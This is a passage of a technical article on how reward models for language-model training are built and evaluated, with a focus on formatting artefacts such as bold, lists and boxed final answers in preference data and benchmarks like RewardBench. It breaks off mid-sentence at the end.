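# Formatting artefacts in reward models and robustness to changes of style

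## Reward models, preference pairs and how they are trained

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Nobody can write down a formula for "good", but people can usually tell which of two responses they prefer, so developers train the reward model on a large collection of these comparisons. It can then score new responses. Developers use the scores to choose among a language model's responses or to train the language model itself. Training the language model with these scores is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT.

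If the preferred responses in the training data happen to contain more bold text, more lists or more boxes around the final answer, the reward model can learn to reward those features instead of the quality people had in mind.

### Where preference pairs come from

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels are relative, so when both responses are wrong, "chosen" means only that one is less bad than the other.

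The oldest source of labels is human annotators, who see a prompt with two responses and say which is better, often on a scale that also records by how much. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest edition November 2026) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work, that doesn't allow ties. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response was preferred. Human labels cost a dollar or more each, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt. They are also noisy. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that disagreement between annotators limits the accuracy of reward models to 60 to 70% on older human-labelled test sets.

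A language model can label a preference pair for less than a cent. The developer gives it instructions, the prompt and the responses, and asks it to rate the responses or choose the better one. UltraFeedback, the first prominent dataset of this sort, pairs the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while machine labels have low noise and high bias. GPT-4 as a judge tends to favour longer answers and text like its own, so the chosen responses in a dataset it labels are slightly more likely to resemble GPT-4's. An early judging prompt, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, explicitly tells the model to ignore length.

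A developer can also make preference pairs without judging the responses, by having a strong and a weak language model answer the same prompt and labelling the strong model's response as chosen. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, independently settled on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 to write the chosen responses and the 0.6-billion-parameter version to write the rejected ones. The theory behind this, delta learning, holds that the difference between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. But two such models differ in many ways besides quality. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) object to benchmarks built this way because a reward model could do well on them by recognising the stronger model's style.

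When a program can check the answer, developers pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. For a request with a constraint, such as "start each sentence with the letter g", they have a model generate one response with the constraint in the prompt and one without it, then record both as responses to the full prompt.

### From two scores to a loss

The standard training loss rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. A network's scores can be negative, so the strength of a response becomes $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score. With $y^+$ for the chosen response, $y^-$ for the rejected one and $x$ for the prompt, dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(x,y^+)}$ gives

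$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of this probability,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}=-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

and training adjusts the network's weights to make its average over all pairs small.

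If the reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the margin is 1.5, the probability $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, and the loss is $-\ln 0.82$, or about 0.20. If the two scores are swapped, the margin becomes −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70, so a pair in the wrong order produces a much larger correction. Adding ten to both scores would leave the margin and the loss unchanged. A Bradley–Terry score therefore means little by itself and has to be compared with another score for the same prompt. The loss is about 0.007 at a margin of 5 and keeps falling as the margin widens, but it never reaches zero. The formula contains no term for why annotators chose a response, so any feature that distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one can help to widen the margin.

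The plain loss also treats slight and strong preferences the same. Meta's developers tried to fix this in Llama 2 by subtracting an offset from the margin, using a larger offset when annotators had a stronger preference. They dropped the offset in Llama 3 when the gains shrank with scale.

If the data hold a rating $s$ for each response, the reward model can learn to reproduce the ratings. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, write this regression loss as

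$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-s)^2\big].$$

If annotators had rated the responses 3 and 1, the same scores of 2.0 and 0.5 would have squared errors of 1 and 0.25, which average 0.625. Both scores are too low under regression, which depends on their absolute values, even though they already rank the pair correctly under Bradley–Terry.

### Kinds of reward model

The most common design is a classifier with a scalar output. The developer adds a small linear layer to an existing language model, which turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still treats this design as conventional.

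A generative judge still generates text, like the language model it is built from. It usually receives a prompt with two responses, writes a comparison and ends with a verdict, A or B. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges that first write criteria for the case at hand or, in mathematics and code, solve the problem themselves. Another variant asks the model whether a single response is good and takes the probability of the word "Yes" as the score.

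The implicit reward comes for free with a language model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method described below. It compares the probability $\pi_\theta$ that the trained model assigns to a response with the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under a frozen reference model, usually the model before training:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

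where $\beta$ is a fixed coefficient. This reward seems to depend more on exact wording than a classifier's does. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss, and the implicit kind usually came out less accurate when the test responses were paraphrases or translations. Their analysis points to the cause: raising the implicit reward of one response can leave the reward of a differently worded equivalent where it was, or even lower it.

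A process reward model scores each step in a chain of reasoning, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect, whereas the other three kinds normally score the whole response.

### What developers do with the scores

In all of the uses below, the language model whose responses the reward model scores is called the policy.

Best-of-n selection is the simplest use of a reward model. The policy writes *n* responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models this way with *n* set to 16.

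DPO trains the policy on preference pairs directly. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the implicit reward in the place of the score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

The DPO loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, but it does need preference labels, which a reward model can supply cheaply. The developer samples several responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and labels a high scorer as chosen and a low scorer as rejected. Some variants repeat this during training so that the pairs reflect the current policy.

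With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the reward model sits inside the training loop. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights so as to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is a penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the frozen starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A further network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the response. The actual reward minus this estimate is the advantage $A$: where it is positive, the update makes the words of the response more likely, and where it is negative, less likely. PPO limits the size of the step by maximising

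$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the new probability of a word divided by its old one. Once a word with positive advantage has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, the gradient drops to zero and the current batch pushes it no further. The next batch can. Best-of-n can only choose among things the policy already writes, but PPO may run for thousands of batches, and a small quirk in the scores has that many chances to shape the policy.

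### Ranking accuracy and RewardBench

Researchers usually test a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a correct ranking. Random scoring gives an accuracy of 50%.

Accuracy does not measure the size of the margin. Liu and colleagues used one reward model to score a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and it got 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47, and the pair still counts as a full success.

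RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, was the first benchmark for reward models and became the most widely used. Its 2,985 prompts fall into four categories, and each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response.

| Category | Pairs | Chosen response against rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Mostly a strong chat model's answer against a much weaker model's, such as GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B |
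| Chat Hard | 456 | Mostly a good answer against one that looks good but misses the instruction, often because it answers a slightly different prompt |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful answer; for 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, an answer against a refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code against code with bugs, in six programming languages (984 pairs); a reference solution against a model's wrong one in mathematics (447 pairs) |

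Within Reasoning, mathematics and code count equally towards the score, although they have different numbers of pairs. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the mathematics pairs are flawed because correct and incorrect solutions also mark their final answers in different ways.

The best open model in the 2024 paper scored 96.9% on Chat and 76.8% on Chat Hard. By March 2025 the leading models scored 95% or more overall, which left little room to tell them apart. RewardBench 2, from June 2025, uses mostly new prompts. In all but one category, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Both versions are still in use, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on each.

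A high score on RewardBench is weak evidence that a reward model is good in general. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the best classifier beat their strongest judge by 95.1 to 90.9 on RewardBench but lost to it by 70.9 to 83.9 on RM-Bench, where the wrong answers are subtler and the style varies. A high RewardBench score is even weaker evidence that a reward model will train a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models of the time, higher RewardBench scores went with worse policies after RLHF. RewardBench 2 is a better guide to best-of-16 selection, where Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between its scores and the results. In PPO, however, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and some top scorers failed to improve the policy because they came from a different base model than the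 policy did.

### Substance, style and formatting

Here is one answer to the question of why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain:

```
Air pressure falls with height. Water boils when its vapour pressure matches the air pressure, so on a mountain it boils at a lower temperature.
```

And here it is again:

```
- **Air pressure** falls with height.
- Water boils when its vapour pressure matches the air pressure, so on a mountain it boils at a **lower temperature**.
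```

The two responses are identical word for word, apart from the hyphens and asterisks. They have the same substance, meaning what a response says or does, which covers its facts, reasoning, working code and fit to the request. They differ in style, which is how a response presents that substance, and more narrowly in formatting. Formatting is the visible markup, which consists of bold, lists, headers, and final-answer markers such as the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, which draws a frame around a result. Style also includes wording, length and tone, which are not formatting. Replacing "lower" with "higher" in the last clause would make the substance wrong without changing the style.

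Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench on this distinction. It includes every response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown, the markup in the second version above. Their cat example also had a third sentence, which repeated the false one about entanglement and added a closing clause on the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. This third sentence scored 4.66, higher than the correct answer.

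A reward model receives a response as a string of characters, including any asterisks, so the two answers about boiling water are different inputs and can get different scores. Whether the scores should differ depends on what the user asked for and what the score is meant to measure.

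## When a formatting feature counts as an artefact

A formatting feature is an artefact if it predicts which responses in a dataset are labelled "chosen", but changing it without changing the substance should not change the intended judgement. Suppose the score is meant to measure whether an explanation is correct. Removing the bold from an explanation of boiling water doesn't make the physics less accurate, so if chosen responses in the training data contain more bold than rejected ones, bold is an artefact in that dataset.

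In symbols, let $J(x,y)$ be the intended judgement of response $y$ to prompt $x$, let $f(y)$ be the amount of a feature in the response, and let $y'$ be a counterfactual rewrite, a version of $y$ in which only that feature has changed. The feature is an artefact when

$$J(x,y')=J(x,y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\big(y_1\text{ is chosen}\mid f(y_1)>f(y_2)\big)\neq\tfrac12.$$

Researchers call the property on the left counterfactual invariance. Anyone with the dataset can check the inequality on the right by counting, but that cannot establish the invariance, because the dataset rarely contains the rewrite and because choosing $J$ means deciding what the score is for.

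### Why correlation cannot settle the matter

Correlation with the label is not enough to make a feature illegitimate. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives a toy example of restaurant reviews, half about pizza and half about sushi, by reviewers who tend to like pizza. A pizza review is positive with probability $(1+\alpha)/2$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly food and opinion are correlated. At $\alpha=0.6$ that probability is 80%, so the word "pizza" predicts a good review. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review just as positive. The word "amazing" also predicts a good review, but a classifier should use it.

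Correlation with the label isn't necessary for a feature to be an artefact either. At $\alpha=0$ pizza and praise are uncorrelated, but a classifier that relied on the food would still be making a mistake. A legitimate feature can also be uncorrelated with the label. Suppose positive reviews are split evenly between "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", and negative ones between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Each of these words occurs equally often in good and bad reviews, so none of them predicts the label by itself, although adding "n't" reverses the meaning of every sentence.

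Eisenstein concludes that almost every feature of real language will correlate with the label to some degree, and that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task. *RRM* (2024) examines the same problem in reward models, using a causal graph of the prompt, the two responses, the preference label and a "context-free artifact", meaning anything that depends on the responses alone, such as length, bold or a stock opening phrase. The graph for the desired judgement has no arrow from the artefact to the label. Standard training cannot distinguish this graph from one with the arrow, because both can produce the same preference pairs.

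Making the scores statistically independent of the feature doesn't fully solve this. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that independence is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. A reward model could score lists high and prose low on half of all prompts, and do the opposite on the other half. Its scores overall would be independent of whether a response is a list, but turning any single response into a list would still change its score.

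### How often formatting goes with the label

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted seven patterns in the preferred and unpreferred responses of four preference datasets from 2024 or earlier. LMSYS-Arena contains votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers to their own questions. AlpacaEval compares responses from 258 models with GPT-4's on 805 prompts, using GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 also labelled UltraFeedback. RLHFlow-Preference is a cleaned mixture of open datasets, including UltraFeedback. Each cell below gives the figure for preferred responses first. Length is in words, and the other rows give the percentage of responses with the pattern.

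| | RLHFlow-Preference | LMSYS-Arena | AlpacaEval | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Mixed | Human | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Pairs | 700,000 | 49,865 | 169,927 | 61,135 |
| Length | 167 / 140 | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 | 198 / 175 |
| Bold | 2.40 / 1.74 | 7.61 / 4.54 | 42.76 / 16.78 | 3.15 / 2.62 |
| List | 14.99 / 10.77 | 38.84 / 31.67 | 61.73 / 49.96 | 34.52 / 27.88 |
| Emoji | 0.49 / 0.61 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 1.99 / 1.40 | 1.08 / 1.00 |
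| Exclamation mark | 15.41 / 15.93 | 18.52 / 15.77 | 23.34 / 21.84 | 22.50 / 23.96 |
| Link | 2.15 / 1.89 | 1.20 / 1.08 | 1.58 / 1.32 | 3.17 / 2.32 |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58 / 5.19 | 7.30 / 6.45 | 10.08 / 9.11 | 10.94 / 11.73 |

In all four datasets, preferred responses are longer and contain more bold text and more lists. Zhang and colleagues conclude that humans and GPT-4 share these preferences, but that GPT-4's are typically stronger and extend to emojis and links, which humans do not favour.

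The conclusion about emojis and links is less certain than the one about bold and lists. Human votes lean the same way as GPT-4's on both features, but only slightly. For emojis, the difference between 0.73% and 0.62% is about 55 responses in nearly 50,000. GPT-4's gap for emojis is even smaller in UltraFeedback, where the gaps are generally modest and the preferred responses even have fewer exclamation marks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately before the ratings were averaged into a preference.

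The rows of the table also overlap. A longer answer has more room for a list or a bold phrase, so length may explain part of the gap in formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the French arena Compar:IA, measures five kinds of Markdown formatting separately from length and from properties of the language such as readability. Longer texts also tend to have a lower share of distinct words, so the analysis also computes this share within a moving window of 50 tokens.

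### Where the correlation comes from

Some of the preference for formatting comes from people's taste. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of the Skywork reward models. Where only one response had list-style formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. That correlation could have many causes, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also had a language model rewrite answers to make them more structured, and showed 100 of the resulting pairs to three raters each. Structure correlated substantially more strongly with these raters' choices than with the annotators' choices in the training data. This is good evidence that people like structure, although the raters may have noticed it more because little else differed.

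The link between formatting and preference varies with the rater. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) compares raters' votes with an AI annotator's view of which response showed more of a given trait. Its measure, called strength, runs from −1 to 1 and is the agreement beyond chance multiplied by the share of pairs in which the AI annotator could pick one response. In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from summer 2024, structured formatting had the highest strength of any trait, 0.17, ahead of factual correctness at 0.11. On MultiPref, a dataset in which several kinds of rater judged the same pairs, structured formatting scored 0.22 to 0.23 for experts, 0.25 to 0.26 for non-experts and 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo. This may be because experts rely less on simple cues. The paper stresses that these are correlations and do not show what the raters meant to reward.

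Another part of the correlation comes from the models that wrote the responses, because they format differently. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT tended to put key points in bold and add headers, while many of Claude's responses had neither. If the better model also formats more, formatting will predict the label even when nobody judging the responses cares about formatting.

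The effect can be large. Suppose a strong model beats a weak one on 80% of prompts, purely on content. It uses bold in 60% of its responses and the weak model in 10%, regardless of how good the response is. Exactly one response has bold in 58% of pairs: the strong model's in 54% and the weak model's in 4%. The response with bold then wins

$$\frac{0.54\times0.8+0.04\times0.2}{0.58}\approx 76\%$$

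of these pairs. Some of the huge gap for bold in AlpacaEval may have arisen like this, since its 258 models differ greatly in quality. It can't be the whole story, because GPT-4 Turbo also favoured bold when Zhang and colleagues showed it pairs that were identical except for the bold.

Finally, a correlation can be an accident of how a dataset was built. For example, in datasets for recognising whether one sentence contradicts another, crowdworkers who had to write a contradiction often just negated the original sentence, so "not" strongly predicted the label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that this correlation is absent from text written under more natural conditions. Similarly, the final answers in RewardBench's mathematics pairs are marked differently by accident.

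Formatting can also be associated with rejected responses by accident. Zhang and colleagues found that in the Safety category of RewardBench, only the rejected response had a list in 8.4% of pairs, and only the chosen response had one in 3.7%. This is probably because the chosen response is often a refusal, which seldom needs a list, while a response that gives harmful instructions often does.

A count of labels mixes these causes. The effect of raters' taste should remain when they compare two versions of the same answer. A correlation due to the generators should shrink when both responses come from the same model, and an accidental correlation should disappear in data collected differently. These two correlations are artefacts by the definition above, since adding bold to the weak model's answer would not improve it. Taste is harder to classify, because the intended judgement may include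 it.

### Hard cases

If a user asks for a bulleted list, turning the list into prose makes the response worse, so the list is part of the substance, which includes fit to the request. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) defines the artefact as whatever shapes the response independently of the prompt and the intention behind it. Under this definition, bullets are an artefact in reply to a yes-or-no question but not when the user asked for them.

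Still, a requested list full of errors is a bad response. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, have a useful way to describe such features. Write $Y(f)$ for the label an example would have with the feature and $Y(\neg f)$ for the label it would have without it. For a label $c$, the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are

$$\text{PN}=P\big(Y(\neg f)\neq c\mid f,\,Y=c\big),\qquad \text{PS}=P\big(Y(f)=c\mid \neg f,\,Y\neq c\big).$$

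The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that removing a feature would lose the label, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding it would produce the label. When the label is the sentiment of a film review, the director's name has a low PN and a low PS. The word "not" has a high PN and a low PS when the label is contradiction. The same is true of a list the user requested when the label is "good response". Joshi and colleagues argue that a model should be invariant to features like the director's name but has to use features like "not", together with the context. When they removed a feature like "not" from a model's internal representation, performance fell significantly.

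How useful headers are depends on the length of the answer. In a two-thousand-word guide, they help the reader find the right part, and removing them makes the guide less useful even though every fact is still there. In a three-sentence answer, they do nothing. A reward model that adds the same bonus in both cases has learned a shortcut. If the score is only meant to measure correctness, headers shouldn't affect it at any length.

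Minified code has had its spaces and line breaks stripped out and its variable names shortened to a letter or two, but it runs exactly as before. If a score is meant to measure whether code passes its tests, the minified and original versions should tie, and a preference for the readable layout is an artefact. A programmer who has to maintain the code has good reason to prefer the readable version, so the same preference is correct if the score is meant to measure maintainability. A developer therefore has to decide what the score should measure before calling any feature an artefact.

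A paraphrase that also shifts the tone is a poor test of whether wording is an artefact. Suppose a rewrite keeps all the medical facts in an answer to a worried patient but turns a gentle explanation into a blunt one. If the reward model's score drops, the cause may be the new wording or the bluntness, and a lower score for bluntness could be reasonable because tone matters to this user.

Some users prefer plain text, perhaps because their screen shows Markdown as raw asterisks. If the prompt mentions this preference, bold makes the response worse and should lower the score. If the prompt doesn't mention it, a reward model that sees only the prompt and the response can't account for it.

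### When users want different things

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark built around legitimate differences in preference. For each task, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence. Each of these has five levels, and any two responses had to differ by at least eight levels in total. A model then wrote a prompt for each response, meant to make that response the only suitable one. For a question about armed robbery, a terse and formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one goes with a request to explain the offence to teenagers at a workshop. With two paraphrases of each prompt, each of the 1,097 tasks has twelve prompts. Zhou and Li also checked that the mathematical answers were correct and the code ran, so that the responses would differ in style rather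 than correctness.

This design penalises any fixed preference for a style. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four responses in the same order would get 50% of the pairs right, because each pair appears with both labels. It would pick the right response out of four 25% of the time. Among the 24 reward models, the highest accuracy was 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on picking from four. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, whose score is an implicit reward, reached 55.38% and 31.07%, not much better than ignoring the prompt. Complete indifference to style wouldn't help either, because a reward model that gave all four responses the same score could not choose between them.

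RMGAP's main weakness is that language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, all in English. Real users seldom describe the style they want so clearly. None of the five dimensions is Markdown itself, though structural coherence is closely related.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests reward models on preferences that the prompt leaves out. Its chosen responses satisfy a list of things that a particular user wants from the answer, and its rejected responses deliberately avoid them. For meeting these wishes, human annotators gave the chosen responses average marks of 4.84 to 4.93 out of five and the rejected ones 1.44 to 1.49. The gap was much smaller on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, at 4.89 to 4.99 against 4.30 to 4.72. The best reward model reached 75.94% accuracy in its strongest subject area. In the main test, the reward models did not see the user's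 profile, so they had to infer the user's wishes from the question. Low accuracy in this test is partly due to missing information, which training on cleaner labels would not supply.

### Is style part of quality?

Lambert objects to treating style as superficial because he sees it as closely tied to the information itself. He says this is why an old story retold well can become a new bestseller. He attributes the very high Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 models to a more succinct, clever and fun personality, which he considers of real value to users. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) similarly lists format, conciseness and clarity among the features that determine human preference.

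Researchers disagree about what makes a reward model unbiased. Zhang and colleagues compare responses that are identical except for one pattern, and expect an unbiased model to score the version with the pattern higher about 50% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues expect it to do so about as often as people prefer that version. A reward model that favoured lists as often as people do would be biased by Zhang's standard but well calibrated by Bharadwaj's. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were close to human raters on structure, and training them to disfavour it slightly reduced their agreement with people.

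Zhang and colleagues reply that even a real human preference can do harm once a policy trains on it, because formatting is much easier to change than content. Suppose that adding a list and correcting a factual error each raise the score by 0.5, and that this matches what raters want. The policy can add a list to every response but can correct an error only where it has the knowledge, so training will produce lists much faster than corrections. The people who supply the labels also differ from the people who use the model, because a small group of annotators stands in for a very large group of users.

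This reply holds even if the taste is sound, because preference pairs record the taste only at the amount of formatting in the data. Someone who prefers an answer with one list to an answer with none may not want lists in every answer, but a reward model can keep raising the score for lists by the same amount.

Lambert concedes that many developers took chattiness (length, heavy Markdown, emojis and lists) much too far, and that their large gains on automatic benchmarks did not bring proportionate gains in Arena. He also thinks longer answers can seem more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. But he thinks Starling Beta, an open model from March 2024, handled the trade-off well. Its responses got longer during training, and he attributes its ten-place rise in Arena to the extra length helping the raters.

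For a reward model that checks mathematics or code, Zhang and colleagues' 50% is the better standard, because putting an answer in a list doesn't affect whether it is correct. For open-ended chat, the human rate makes more sense, but it must be measured separately for each kind of prompt. A single average over all prompts would give bullets the same bonus in an answer to a yes-or-no question as in a packing list.

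## Final-answer markers in mathematical preference data

Wu and colleagues pointed out that in every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the chosen response gives its final answer in `\boxed{}` and the rejected response gives it under an "# Answer" header. A one-line program that always picked the response with the box would get all 447 pairs right without doing any mathematics. These pairs count for a ninth of the overall score in the 2024 RewardBench paper.

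### How the markers got into the pairs

The questions come from MATH, a dataset of competition problems with reference solutions that put the final answer in a box. Lambert and colleagues used these solutions as the chosen responses. They took the rejected responses from PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled each step of solutions that a fine-tuned GPT-4 wrote for MATH problems. They kept only the problems on which this model made an error.

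The fine-tuned model marked its answers differently from the reference solutions. For a PRM800K problem on the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, the reference solution ends with `\boxed{40,\!000}`, while the model's solution ends with the header "# Answer" and the wrong value 320,000. Both markers show where the answer is, and neither indicates quality within its own source, since the model also used the header for its correct answers. The marker predicts the label perfectly because RewardBench took every correct solution from the references and every incorrect solution from the model.

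Lambert and colleagues checked their pairs by hand for correctness, but this kind of check can't detect the artefact, because a correctly labelled pair can still contain it. RM-Bench avoids the problem by design. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write both the correct and the incorrect solution to each of its 529 mathematics problems, so differences in habits between generators don't reveal the label.

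### Swapping the markers

In their Swap Format test, one of 28 transformations in reWordBench, Wu and colleagues exchanged the two markers and left the reasoning alone. Their example asks for angle B of a triangle inside a circle, where AB is a diameter and angle A is 14°. The correct solution puts the right angle at C and subtracts 14° and 90° from 180° to get 76°. The incorrect solution also mentions the right angle in a semicircle but puts it at B, which gives 90°. Only the endings change:

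| | End of the correct solution | End of the incorrect solution |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `\boxed{76^\circ}` | `# Answer`, then 90 |
| Swap Format | `# Answer`, then 76° | `The answer is \boxed{90}` |

The question doesn't require either marker, and 76° is correct in both versions. A reward model that scored only the mathematics would therefore rank the pair the same way both times.

Wu and colleagues tested seven classifiers from the top ten on the RewardBench leaderboard of 2 December 2024, and three leading generative judges. The results apply to that generation of reward models. The table gives ranking accuracy on the mathematics pairs, with changes in percentage points calculated from unrounded figures.

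| Reward model | Kind | Original | Swap Format | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Classifier | 93% | 80% | −13 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Classifier | 91% | 86% | −6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 95% | 73% | −23 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Classifier | 98% | 91% | −8 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | Classifier | 55% | 53% | −2 |
| InternLM2-20B | Classifier | 94% | 95% | +1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Classifier | 91% | 71% | −19 |
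| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | Judge | 95% | 80% | −15 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | Judge | 97% | 83% | −15 |
| Self-taught-evaluator-Llama3.1-70B | Judge | 84% | 79% | −5 |

Eight of the ten models lose five points or more, and the average loss is about ten points. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rises from one pair in twenty to more than one in four.

Wu and colleagues also found that the chosen responses' scores fell by a large amount when the header replaced the box, while the rejected responses' scores rose when the box replaced the header. Awkward text introduced by the edit can't explain both changes, since it should have lowered both scores. But because every edit changes both markers, the swap can't show whether the box raises the score or the header lowers it.

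Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had to rebuild reWordBench from its description for *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* because the data had not been released. Without that data, it is hard to repeat the tests that depend on a particular paraphrasing model. This matters less for Swap Format, because the original pairs are public and the edit is mechanical.

### What a drop in accuracy measures

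A simple model helps with reading the table. Let $\Delta$ be the margin that a pair would have if both responses used the same marker, and let $b$ be the extra score that a response gets for having a box instead of a header. The two margins are then

$$m_{\text{original}}=\Delta+b,\qquad m_{\text{swapped}}=\Delta-b.$$

If $b$ is positive, the swap turns a correct ranking into an incorrect one exactly when $\Delta$ lies between $-b$ and $b$, so the loss of accuracy is the share of pairs in that range. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the marker outweighed everything else in the two solutions in about 23% of pairs. Its accuracy with identical markers would be between 73% and 95%, so the original accuracy is too high and the swapped accuracy is too low. Real reward models need not add the same bonus to every response, but the formula shows that the loss depends on the size of the bonus and the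 size of the other differences in score.

This matters for InternLM2-20B, the only model whose accuracy did not fall after the swap. Its accuracy rose by one point, which is only four or five pairs. The result shows that a reward model could reach 94% on these pairs without help from the markers, but not that InternLM2-20B is indifferent to boxes. Its bonus for boxes may be near zero, or it may be sizeable but too small to overturn the model's score margins. The second explanation is plausible because Wu and colleagues found that some of their other transformations changed the scores drastically while hardly affecting accuracy.

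QRM-Llama3.1-8B lost only two points, but its accuracy of 55% was barely distinguishable from chance, since random guessing on 447 pairs would usually land within five points of 50%. If the model had relied on the box, its accuracy would have been far above 50% before the swap and far below it afterwards. It seems to have responded to neither the marker nor the mathematics, so its small loss is not evidence of robustness. The low accuracy is also odd, because Wu and colleagues chose the model for its high place on the leaderboard. In their runs it ranked only 71% of all RewardBench pairs correctly, so they may have run it differently from the way the leaderboard did.

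### Other differences between the solutions

Swap Format removes the advantage of the box but leaves other cues to which solution is correct. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, observed that the correct solutions in RewardBench consistently have fewer steps than the incorrect ones. People wrote the correct solutions, which are typically shorter and less detailed than the incorrect ones written by a model. *AceMath* (2024), a report on training models for mathematics, suggests that this difference may partly explain why reward models score above 95% on these problems. InternLM2-20B's score of 94% could therefore partly reflect the number of steps or the style of human writing.

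Kim and colleagues built RewardMATH to remove this advantage. GPT-4 rewrites the human solution, so that a model has written the correct response too, and the reward model must score it above nine incorrect solutions from various models. Most reward models managed this for only about 30% of problems or fewer. Part of the fall comes from having nine rivals instead of one. A reward model that ranked each pair correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would beat all nine in

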